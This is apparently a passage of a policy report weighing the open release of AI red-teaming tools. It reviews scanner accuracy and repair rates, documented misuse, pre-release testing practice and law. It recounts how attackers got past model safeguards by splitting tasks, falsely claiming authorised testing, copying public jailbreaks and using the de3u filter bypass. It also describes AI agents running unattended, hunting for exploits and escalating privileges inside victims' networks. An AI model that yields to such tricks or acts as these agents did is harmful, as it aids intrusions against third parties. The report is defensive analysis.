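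These are the makers' own figures. Forkast, in a preview of the talk, gave a lower exploit success rate of 56% and cautioned that nobody had independently verified the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 was several versions old by August, so the small model came close to an older commercial system, not necessarily to the best one then available. Any saving would apply only to the scan, and somebody would still have to check the findings for 150,000 agents and repair the faults. Attackers would save the same money, and a model that seldom refuses would be just as useful to them.

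Other scanners examine the add-ons that agents install, and they don't agree with one another much better than the 2024 tools did. *After the Party* (2026) found that three scanners covering a public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent gave conflicting verdicts on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, or 38%. Some conflict is natural because the scanners inspect different features. But on a reference set of cases, even the scanner that caught the most found only 61% of the skills it should have flagged.

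A scanner can also flag a malicious file for an unrelated reason, without detecting the attack. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a test of scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and Tencent on skills into which the researchers had planted prompt injections. They counted alarms in two ways to account for these accidental hits. A team acting on one could fix the wrong thing and leave the injection in place.

### From finding to fixing

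In the break-even model, r is the share of its weaknesses that a company fixes after it starts testing. In an invented example, a tool tries attacks on half of the weaknesses, its detector catches 90% of those, and the company fixes two thirds of the ones caught. These shares multiply, so r is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 30%. With r at 30%, release could not break even once attempts rose by more than about 43%, even if every company took part.

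r is most likely to be high for agents, because the company that deploys one can often repair it. NVIDIA reports that over six months its red team kept finding the same four faults in the agents it assessed: missing access control, tools that let an attacker run any code, unrestricted outgoing network connections, and passwords or keys stored in plain text. It recommends strict limits outside the model, since attackers routinely get past written instructions and judge models. If the retailer limits its order tool to the logged-in customer's orders, it can retest that repair without a judge by checking whether the tool returns another person's order.

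Usually only the developer can repair a weakness inside the model itself. The clearest public accounts of such repairs come from the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, which test systems for OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both institutes successive versions of its classifiers, the filters that detect jailbreaks. The institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, these included universal jailbreaks and disguised text, and Anthropic responded by changing the safeguard's architecture as well as individual filters.

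OpenAI gives a similar account of joint tests, saying that quick feedback helped it fix flaws. According to BrainAI Pro's summary of OpenAI's post, *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI, which runs the service itself, fixed the flaws within one business day.

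Giving testers successive versions is a form of retesting. The most direct evidence would be the same attack's success rate before and after a repair, but no such figures seem to be public. The nearest substitute is the time a break takes, which Davies described as rising from ten minutes to seven hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute's red team, which he leads, needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. These tests involved different models and goals, so the times are only roughly comparable, but they fit the view that repairs slow attacks without ending them.

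These results should not be credited to free scanners. CyberScoop reported that the companies gave government researchers access to their models, classifiers and training data. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team that includes specialists in attacking machine-learning systems and works closely with developers. The team also automates attacks, and The Star describes a custom program that sent thousands of questions to one system until its safeguards failed. But the team writes such programs for a particular target and reports its findings to people who can change that system. A small company that runs garak on its supplier's model can see only the replies, and may have no contact at the supplier.

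Skill also affects how much a team gains from the free tools. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) also reports that PyRIT sped up the work of Microsoft's testers, but those testers already knew what to look for. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) argues that PyRIT's users must know which attacks suit which target and how to combine its converters. That paper promotes a competing system, whose makers have a reason to stress the difficulty, but Fujitsu's comparison also found that PyRIT required a lot of prompt writing. Open tools probably most help defenders who have the skill to use them but not the time to build their own, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect much the same of attackers.

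## Documented misuse of published methods and tools

Investigators have documented real misuse of AI models, but they have rarely connected the attackers to anything a researcher or company published. They usually know only that someone got past a model's safeguards, not where that person learned to do it.

The evidence linking misuse to open publication is strongest when investigators name a public tool that the attacker used. It is weaker when they only recognise a public method, such as a jailbreak prompt copied from a website. In most of the recent cases, nobody has traced the jailbreak to a source. It also matters whether an attack took place or someone only boasted of one on a forum, and whether a named tool attacks AI systems or uses AI to attack ordinary computers. Nearly all the tools named by investigators target ordinary computers.

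### Jailbreaks copied from public sources

People began sharing jailbreaks in public within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. They grouped similar prompts into 131 clusters and found 28 accounts that kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Five of the jailbreaks had a 95% success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

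Eight months is a long time for such an effective prompt to survive, given that developers could read the same websites. In 2023, at least, publication did not reliably lead to the quick fixes that its supporters expect. Shen and colleagues studied the prompts but not what people did with them, and many of the users may have been merely curious or bored.

In *Malla*, Lin, Cui and colleagues (2024) looked for people who offered such access to others. They searched underground marketplaces and forums, and two public sites where anyone can host a chatbot, and found 212 malicious services and projects in data running to October 2023. Of these, 198 were on the public hosting sites and only 14 came from the underground. The operators used eight language models, some commercial and others open models that seldom refused. The researchers also recovered 182 prompts that got past the safeguards of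 commercial models.

A seller of this kind gives a working jailbreak to customers who could not have written one. But all customers lose access at once if the model's supplier blocks the prompt or closes the seller's account. Services built on open-weight models don't have this problem. Cybersecurity Help's *Cybercriminals weaponize jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes later examples of both kinds of service on BreachForums, a forum for stolen data and hacking tools. One seller had built a wrapper around xAI's Grok that contained instructions to produce harmful content.

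Both studies describe models that are now several generations old. They show that jailbreaks were publicly available and that there was a market for them, but neither measures how much crime resulted.

In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence group published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a review of how hackers had used its Gemini models. The review gives an unusually clear account of criminals trying public jailbreaks. A few copied the prompts, changed the last instruction and asked for malicious code, and Gemini refused. Google was assessing its own product, but the result fits FAR.AI's expectation that developers block jailbreak wording once it has circulated widely.

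Microsoft has documented a case in which a published tool helped people get past safeguards. In December 2024 it sued a group for using stolen access keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service and generate harmful images. The group used a program called de3u, which let customers make images without writing code and tried to stop the service from rewriting prompts that would trigger its filters. TechCrunch reported in January 2025 that GitHub had hosted the program's code. The misuse is clearly linked to a named tool, but the developers built de3u for abuse, and it was of little use without stolen keys. The case is better evidence of the danger of publishing a ready-made bypass than of publishing a scanner.

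### What developers have found on their own services

Happe and colleagues reviewed the periodic reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish on the abuse they detect. They found that attackers mainly used language models to speed up familiar work: gathering information, writing and debugging malware, and composing deceptive messages. Novel attacks were rare. In February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models, Microsoft similarly said it had not seen significant attacks that relied on the models.

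The attacks became more serious in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November, it reported an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a state-backed group in China. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, and said that the attackers had breached a small number of the targets, none of them US federal systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators* also recounts the attribution and the breaches.

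Anthropic said the attackers in the espionage case got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the attack into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be a security company doing authorised tests. Researchers had published both tricks, and FAR.AI's collection of techniques includes false claims of authority. But an attacker could easily think of either without reading a paper, so the case is poor evidence about the effects of publication.

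The campaign has a much clearer link to conventional tools. Anthropic said the attackers relied mostly on open-source penetration-testing software and wrote little malware of their own. Claude's role was to run these programs, which had been free for years.

### Trim's jailbreaks and attack platform

The evidence for the best-known case of 2026 is two posts in a Russian-language crime forum. Maor (2026) describes them in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, written for Cato Networks, a security company. On 13 March a new member calling himself Trim posted six methods for getting Claude Opus to write malware. He said that his income depended on them and that one worked 90% of the time. On 21 June he posted about AI Pentest Checker, a platform that scans websites for weaknesses and uses Claude Opus 4.8 to work on the most serious ones.

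News coverage made the case sound more advanced than the posts do. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, wrote that Trim was selling a commercial product, but Maor says that Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help him make money. Mascellino also dated the first post to 31 March. Maor names no victim, paying customer or attack that used the platform. Another forum member replied to the March post and confirmed the methods, which is some evidence that they worked, but not the kind that FAR.AI's tests provide.

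The source of the jailbreaks has not been established. Trim could have invented them, adapted published research or learned them from other criminals. The scanning tools are easier to trace. The platform connects the AI models to 14 of them, including Nuclei and ffuf, which are free and widely used by legitimate testers. Trim's firmest link to open publication is therefore again through conventional security tools.

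Trim said he had adapted the platform's instructions to Claude from a leaked system prompt for Claude Fable 5. A system prompt is the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Maor considers the leak enormously significant because an attacker who knows the exact wording of the rules can work around each of them. That seems too strong, because a system prompt doesn't reveal what the developer trained the model to refuse or how the separate filters work.

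The threat-intelligence company ZeroFox reports in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) that a Russian-language forum user claimed on 10 June, one day after Fable 5's public release, to have extracted the system prompt and bypassed it. ZeroFox also found people discussing and offering Claude jailbreaks on Telegram. Posts like these show that attackers want jailbreaks, but not that the jailbreaks work, since sellers have reason to exaggerate and buyers are unlikely to report them to the police.

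Trim told readers to switch to other models when Claude refused, including a copy of the open-weight model GLM-5 with its refusals removed. This suggests that jailbreaking Claude was useful to him but not essential. If those models were good enough for most of the work, a jailbreak for Claude added less risk than the headlines implied.

### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

In July 2026 the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study of the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram. She carried out 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The former members told her that both of the movement's main factions had used commercial chatbots to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosives.

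Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State taught selected commanders how to use the models. Interviewees from one faction described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, one with 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to prompt and jailbreak the models. If a model refused a request, members could ask the trainers for help, and if a company blocked an account, they moved to another. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, says the factions' AI teams have between five and 20 people.

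Most fighters did not need the skill to use a published method, because they passed their questions up to a trained team and received the answers. A group of hundreds may therefore need only one person who can follow a published method.

Juelich's interviewees described jailbreaking, but the public accounts of her study do not trace the methods to any paper, prompt collection or tool. The trainers may have learned from public sources or by trial and error, which the spare accounts would have made easier. Taking down a GitHub project would not have stopped the in-person training. According to Juelich, it spread by the same routes that had long carried knowledge of weapons and drones.

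The evidence also has limits that much of the coverage left out. Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and they were describing secret work that most fighters never saw. They reported stronger explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but Juelich did not measure how much AI had contributed or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ADF Magazine, a military publication, quoted her as writing that users had "successfully circumvented some safeguards", but some of their questions were general enough that a model might have answered them without a jailbreak.

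The interview dates are also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) places most of the interviews in 2023 and 2024 and some in 2025, while Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) puts the latest interviews in mid-2025. If France 24's date is right, everything the members described happened before the release of the models in FAR.AI's leaderboard. Juelich did not test whether the tactics would still work.

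An outside specialist, Graig Klein of Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. So the claim that the group used chatbots for more than propaganda seems credible. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Gleave of FAR.AI cite the case as a reason to fix jailbreaks urgently. That is reasonable, but the case is not evidence that published testing tools help terrorists.

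### Open agents that attack ordinary computers

Open programs that use AI to break into conventional systems provide the closest comparison with misuse of AI testing tools. Two of these programs alarmed security companies in 2025.

HexStrike AI connects language models to more than 150 security tools, and its developer released it for defenders. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that criminals were discussing the tool on forums within hours of the disclosure of new flaws in Citrix NetScaler, a product that manages network traffic. Some claimed to have exploited the flaws with HexStrike AI and offered access to vulnerable machines for sale. Check Point's evidence was the forum posts, not traces of the tool on a victim's network. Attackers were exploiting NetScaler at the time, but that doesn't show that HexStrike AI helped them.

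In July 2025, a Chinese group called Cyberspike published Villager, which combines the AI model DeepSeek with a standard collection of hacking tools. The security company Straiker counted about 10,000 downloads in two months and warned that criminals could adopt Villager, as they did the legitimate testing tool Cobalt Strike. Straiker did not identify an attack that used Villager, and the downloads could have come from testers, students, automated systems or criminals.

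By July 2026 there was much better evidence, although it concerned a general-purpose agent rather than a security tool. Nous Research released Hermes, an open-source AI agent that can run commands on a computer and remember earlier sessions, in February 2026. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) describes 585 files that attackers left exposed on a server in Hong Kong. The files included logs showing Hermes operating inside the ministry's network in a mode that let it run dangerous commands without approval.

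The evidence is narrower than Happe and colleagues' description of this as a case of an open-source agent hacking the ministry autonomously. Five recovered log files record the agent looking for ways to gain higher privileges, listing files and searching a folder that contained personnel records. Hunt.io and Diachenko could not tell how the attackers first got in, and found no evidence that they had taken the records out. The server also held a custom backdoor and scripts written for the ministry's systems, but the logs do not show who wrote them.

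Thailand's finance ministry had not acknowledged the intrusion when The Record published *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*, and it did not answer the outlet's questions. The country's national cybersecurity bodies had acknowledged the researchers' warning on 15 July. Officials later announced measures against attacks by AI agents without mentioning the case.

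Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a different attacker using Hermes with DeepSeek. This case comes closest to involving a published jailbreak tool, because the attacker's copy of Hermes included the framework's bundled jailbreaking add-on. Unit 42 lists the add-on as available but does not report that the attacker used it. The attacker may have had little need for it, since Unit 42 describes DeepSeek as having minimal safety controls.

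The recovered session, from 7 May 2026, shows an agent choosing its own targets. It downloaded published exploit code for a flaw in Langflow, an AI application builder, found 84 installations and failed to break into any. It then searched GitHub for exploits of other recent flaws, sorted them by popularity and picked one for n8n, a widely used automation program. A search engine listed 25,209 n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40 and found three running vulnerable versions, but their settings blocked the attack.

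The attacker had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. AI did the tedious searching quickly, but every confirmed success relied on published exploit code and a capable person. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its models had refused requests that broke its rules and it had already disabled an account it believed was part of the campaign.

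The agent's choice of exploit suggests that obscurity may now do less than it once did to protect a little-known research project's attack code from misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would notice a publication and understand it. An agent that searches GitHub can find almost everything there and read the instructions.

Happe and colleagues describe JadePuffer, also reported in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely. They do not connect it to a published testing tool.

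### Grading the cases

The table separates the link to open publication from the evidence that an attack took place, because a case can be strong on one and weak on the other.

| Case | Link to open publication | Evidence of misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful images on Azure, 2024 | Named program built to get past safeguards, with code on GitHub | Court case and Microsoft's own records |
| Services studied by Lin and colleagues, 2023 | Jailbreak prompts and open models | Services and projects found online; harm to victims not measured |
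| Public prompts tried on Gemini, by January 2025 | Known public prompts | Google saw the attempts, which failed |
| Espionage campaign with Claude, 2025 | Jailbreak not traced; open conventional tools | Anthropic reported breaches |
| HexStrike AI, 2025 | Named public tool against ordinary computers | Forum claims |
| Villager, 2025 | Named public tool against ordinary computers | Downloads only |
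| Trim, 2026 | Jailbreaks not traced; open conventional scanners | Two forum posts and a reply |
| Boko Haram, reported in 2026 | Jailbreaks not traced | Interviews with former members |
| Thai Ministry of Finance, 2026 | Named general-purpose agent | Attackers' own files |
| Hermes attacker found by Unit 42, 2026 | Named agent and public exploit code; jailbreak add-on not shown to be used | Automated attacks failed, manual ones succeeded |

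None of these cases shows an attacker using a general AI testing framework against somebody else's chatbot or agent. The published tools firmly linked to misuse are mostly conventional hacking software. The jailbreaks in the most alarming cases have no known origin and could have come from a public source, so those cases are not evidence that publication has no effect on misuse.

The table also cannot provide a value for m, the factor by which a release multiplies attacks in the break-even model. Estimating m would require a count of attacks before and after a release and a way to estimate how many would have happened anyway, and nobody has either.

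### Why the record is skewed

Each AI company sees only what happens on its own services. OpenAI could refuse requests from the attacker Unit 42 described and close an account, but it could not see the attacker's sessions with DeepSeek. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no supplier sees the prompts. Documented cases therefore overrepresent attackers who use commercial American models.

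Developers may also know more about a jailbreak than they publish, because describing it could help other attackers and admitting that it was already public could be embarrassing. They may therefore have traced some of the cases that look untraced to outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements in companies' testing programmes prevent the public and policymakers from seeing the true extent of the risk.

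Much of the remaining evidence comes from security companies, which sell protection against the threats they describe. Cato treats Trim as an early example of a broader trend, and the Unit 42 and Hunt.io accounts both promote their companies' products. A security company has more reason to publicise a frightening new tool than to report that a known tool made no difference. The findings may still be accurate, and the two Hermes investigations had access to the attackers' own files.

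Even the best evidence comes from an unusual sample, because both Hermes investigations depended on attackers who left their servers open. In Unit 42's case, the agent itself exposed everything in the attacker's home directory by starting a file server there. More careful attackers may use different tools, or use the same ones more successfully.

Reports also rarely include failed attacks, such as a criminal trying 50 public jailbreaks and giving up, so the known cases make public methods look more effective than they are. Undetected successful attacks have the opposite effect, and there is no way to tell which omission is larger.

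### No known attack with garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo

As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a confirmed attack that used garak, PyRIT or Promptfoo. All three are popular and security companies would be keen to report such a case, so if criminals routinely used them to cause serious, visible damage, somebody would probably have recovered a copy from an attacker's server by now, as Hunt.io and Unit 42 did with Hermes.

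But a lack of reports is weak evidence against quieter use. Suppose each attack with one of these tools has a 1% chance of being traced to the tool and reported. By the rule of three, a lack of reports would be consistent with up to about 300 attacks. If the chance is 0.1%, the limit rises to about 3,000. These percentages are invented, but the true figure is likely to be low because such tools leave no code on the target's computers.

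An attacker might also benefit from a tool without running it. The frameworks contain prompts and templates that anyone can read, so a person who wants one harmful answer can copy a template into a chat window. An investigator would then see a jailbreak of unknown origin, like those in the Trim and Boko Haram cases.

AI companies could find out more about such misuse than they have published. The fixed prompts in garak and PyRIT are public, so a company could search the records of accounts it has banned for serious abuse and count exact or close matches. It would also have to search a sample of ordinary accounts, since researchers and customers use the same prompts for testing, and many of those prompts were circulating before the tools included them. The comparison would miss rewritten prompts and any use of open-weight models, but it would still be better evidence than more forum posts.

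## Whether testing before release has become standard practice

Supporters of open release predict that free tools will make testing before release routine. Whether that has happened depends on the kind of company. By June 2026, at least four leading developers were letting outsiders test their main models before launch, while most publishers of open-weight models had reported nothing similar. Companies that build applications on other people's models are by far the largest group. More of them now check AI products in some way, but surveys rarely cover whether anyone tested the product by attacking it before release.

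### The starting point in 2020

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe interviews that their team at Microsoft held with 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building machine-learning models and to the person responsible for security. Three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer about whether they secured these models. Of the other 25 organisations, 22 said that they did not, and that they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction puts the number without the right tools at 25 of 28, which fits the detailed results only if the three non-answers count as a no.)

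The typical company was probably even less prepared than the 28 organisations in the sample. Eighteen of them had more than 1,000 employees, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields, and ten were cybersecurity organisations. None were startups.

Kumar and colleagues name three free testing tools that already existed, including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the open tool that Lempinen and colleagues found slow to learn. But only five of the 28 organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that such attacks looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware. The tools did not yet cover the theft of models or training data, although 13 answers to a question about the most damaging attack named a theft of this kind.

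So when these organisations said they lacked tools, some probably lacked people who knew what to look for. Others thought testing was someone else's job. Ten of the 28 bought machine learning as a service, and one interviewee expected the supplier to provide robust algorithms. Many security analysts also assumed that software libraries from companies such as Google had already been tested this way.

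### What companies tell surveys

The clearest trend comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with the consultancy Accenture. The Forum asked whether organisations had "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deploying them. The share that said yes rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026, made up of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that do so once.

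That is a big change in one year, and the question covers the right stage, but it does not mention attacks. A company can answer yes whether it reads a supplier's security certificate or sends its chatbot 10,000 hostile prompts. "AI tools" also includes software that a company buys for its own staff, so its answer may reveal little about the products it sells.

The respondents were 804 executives, academics, and civil-society and public-sector security leaders from 92 countries, according to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*. They were not typical either, since people who answer a World Economic Forum cybersecurity survey probably work for organisations that take the subject seriously. If different people answered in the two years, that may explain some of the rise.

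Applause, a company that sells software testing, measured testing practices more directly in its 2025 survey of more than 4,400 people. Data Centre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports that only a third of organisations used rigorous testing practices "like red teaming". That phrase includes other methods, so the share that used red teaming could be lower. Applause also benefits from a finding that most companies test too little. The respondents were relevant, though, since more than 70% of the developers and quality-assurance staff who took part said their organisation was developing AI applications, and 55% named chatbots and customer-support tools as the main product.

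The two surveys differ too much in their samples, years and questions to be combined into an estimate that about half of the organisations that assess AI security do so by attacking the systems.

The least reliable figure is from THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026), which claims in its headline that only 6% of student-facing AI systems are tested. In the survey behind it, by the data-security company Kiteworks, 6% of education organisations said they had red-teamed their AI, so the figure is a share of organisations, not systems. Kiteworks questioned 225 security, IT and risk leaders across ten industries, or about 22 per industry if they were evenly spread. At that size, 6% is one or two organisations, and one more yes would have changed the figure a lot. Education may still be far behind.

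People can also mistake the use of AI in security testing for the testing of AI systems. SANS (2026), which trains security staff, reports that 61% of practitioners use AI in red-team work, up from 33% in 2025. Most of that work could consist of attacks on ordinary networks, so the figure does not measure how many chatbots were attacked before launch.

### What downloads and user counts can show

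Makers of open tools often cite downloads, GitHub stars or well-known users as evidence of adoption. These show interest in a tool, but not whether developers use it to test AI systems before release.

Download counts can overstate or understate how widely a tool is used. Many development teams reinstall their software automatically every time they change their code, so a team that makes 40 changes a day over 250 working days would produce 10,000 downloads a year. A large company might download a tool once, keep an internal copy and share it with hundreds of employees. Stars are even weaker evidence, since they are bookmarks that anyone, including a student or a criminal, can add without running the program.

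A claim that a large company uses a tool is more informative, but it may be true even if only one employee uses it. Even daily use may not involve security testing, because Promptfoo and Inspect also handle ordinary quality checks, such as whether a chatbot answers correctly.

Say 1,000 companies download a scanner and 60% of them run it on their own product. If half of those do so before launch, and half of that group fix what they find, the scanner will have led to changes in 150 products before release. These percentages are invented, and download counts don't measure the real ones. To show that testing made a difference, a company would have to publish when it tested, which version it tested, which attacks it used, what it found and what it changed as a result.

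### Developers of the leading models

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of them answered. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the index's expert panel shares the institute's concerns. Those shared concerns affect the grades more than the record of who tested what, which is the useful part for this section.

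The record shows outside testing before release at four companies.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Access and timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased versions, with the model's reasoning visible in tests of its behaviour; length of access not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular and individual red-teamers | Up to three weeks; versions without safety training or filters; tests finished after broad use inside OpenAI |
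| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Up to three weeks; filters switched off |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Apollo Research, Irregular and several biosecurity advisers | A version without safety training; tests finished before broad use inside Meta |

xAI, which makes Grok, is the exception among the large American developers. Its documentation for Grok 4.1 mentioned no outside testing before release.

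Much of this testing measures what a model can do rather than whether its safeguards hold. The UK institute's cyber test of Claude Opus 4.7, for example, simulated an attack on a company network to see how far the model would get. Scale AI and HandshakeAI checked whether Muse Spark refused harmful requests and resisted jailbreaks, which is closer to what garak or PyRIT does. OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and unpublished details of how its monitoring worked. A developer needs both kinds of test, but a count of outside evaluations will overstate how often anybody attacked the safeguards.

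Testing before release protects the public, but a company's employees and internal systems may already have been exposed to whatever the testers find. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company.

Outside testers are not fully independent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay them, though both say that payment never depends on the result. OpenAI keeps results from the pre-release period confidential unless it approves publication, and both companies decide what their own model documentation includes. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that the leading developers test their models, but much less sure how badly a model performed.

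Open tools probably contributed little, as with the government tests described earlier, because the testers depended on access that only the developer could grant. OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs after those tests, so at least some findings changed a product.

### Publishers of open-weight models

Testing before release matters most for an open-weight model, because the developer can't recall the copies. These models also have the least public information about such testing. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral are the four companies in the Safety Index that regularly publish open-weight models. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing of GLM-5 before release. The institute found no public mention of outside testing before release for the other three companies' models, and none of the three answered its questionnaire.

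A lack of published test results is weak evidence that a company did not test. Chinese developers may test for regulators and publish nothing, since China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion. However, those assessments mostly cover forbidden content, and a model can do well on them and still be easy to jailbreak.

FAR.AI found that an old DeepSeek jailbreak still worked on the company's next model, which is better evidence than silence about testing. Trying old public jailbreaks on a new model is about the easiest security test to run. Either DeepSeek did not run it, or it did and released the model anyway.

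Open tools are more useful for these models than for others because anyone can test the actual model without the developer's permission. FAR.AI also did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But outside testers usually get the model on release day, at the same time as attackers. By then, testers can only warn users and shame the developer into doing better next time.

### Companies that build on other people's models

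The retailer from the earlier example belongs to this group, as do thousands of unaudited companies. The best evidence concerns the makers of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products, five operated a web browser, and 13 were business platforms on which customers build their own agents. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

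The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 of the agents. Staufer and colleagues counted only three agents with documented third-party testing, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, which also make the underlying models.

The share of safety topics with no public information was 44% for chat products, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms, which other companies build on. The eight topics checked for each agent included safeguards and evaluations.

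HubSpot names the firm that carried out a penetration test of its agent builder, Breeze, but publishes neither the method nor the results, so a customer cannot tell whether the testers tried to make the agent misuse its tools or only looked for ordinary flaws in the website. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had no public safety evaluation or third-party test, though it acts with very little supervision. In 2025 security researchers found several ways to control it through prompt injection.

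Testing the underlying model does not make up for this, because many weaknesses appear only when a developer connects the model to tools and data. Only four of the 30 agents had their own safety document: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Companies also tend to leave security to each other. Platforms such as Salesforce's and Zapier's generally offer optional safeguards that the customer must switch on, but the customer may assume, like the interviewee in 2020, that the supplier has taken care of security. If the retailer builds its assistant on such a platform, it may be the only party that knows the assistant can read every shopper's orders.

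Some of these companies may have tested without publishing anything. Staufer and colleagues used only public information and ran no tests. They gave developers four weeks to correct the 30 entries but received substantive comments on only four. Their sample also leans towards large or popular products. An ordinary business with a customer-service bot has less reason to publish test results, and probably less money to run the tests.

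It is hard to say whether disclosure is improving. The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) also found limited information about safety. The second edition covers fewer agents in more depth and selects them by different criteria, so a change in the percentages between editions would not mean much.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have concentrated on the largest developers, and their rules differ a great deal in how much testing they demand.

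The most direct requirement is Article 55 of the EU AI Act, under which providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and open-weight models above that threshold are not exempt. The tests must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The article does not name any tools, so open ones could qualify.

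The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess a model for systemic risk, and must give them enough time and deep access, including to the versions with the fewest safeguards. But a developer can skip outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it made reasonable efforts and could not find an evaluator.

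California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require disclosure. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report that describes, among other things, how far third-party evaluators were involved, but it can lawfully report that none were. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can fine a company that breaks its own framework. California can therefore enforce a company's promise in its framework to red-team every model, but it does not require companies to make that promise.

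In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights this requirement, which neither of the other two states has. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the difference as a move from self-reporting to verification. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026).

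According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the audit rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the outcome. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer has to post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

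That is far more than a customer can learn about most AI products today. But the auditor examines whether the developer complied with its duties, and probably does not have to attack the model. A company that promised only modest testing and carried it out could pass the audit.

The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

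| Rule | Who has to follow it | Attack testing | Outside check | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Required | Not required by the article | August 2025; August 2027 for models already on sale in August 2025 |
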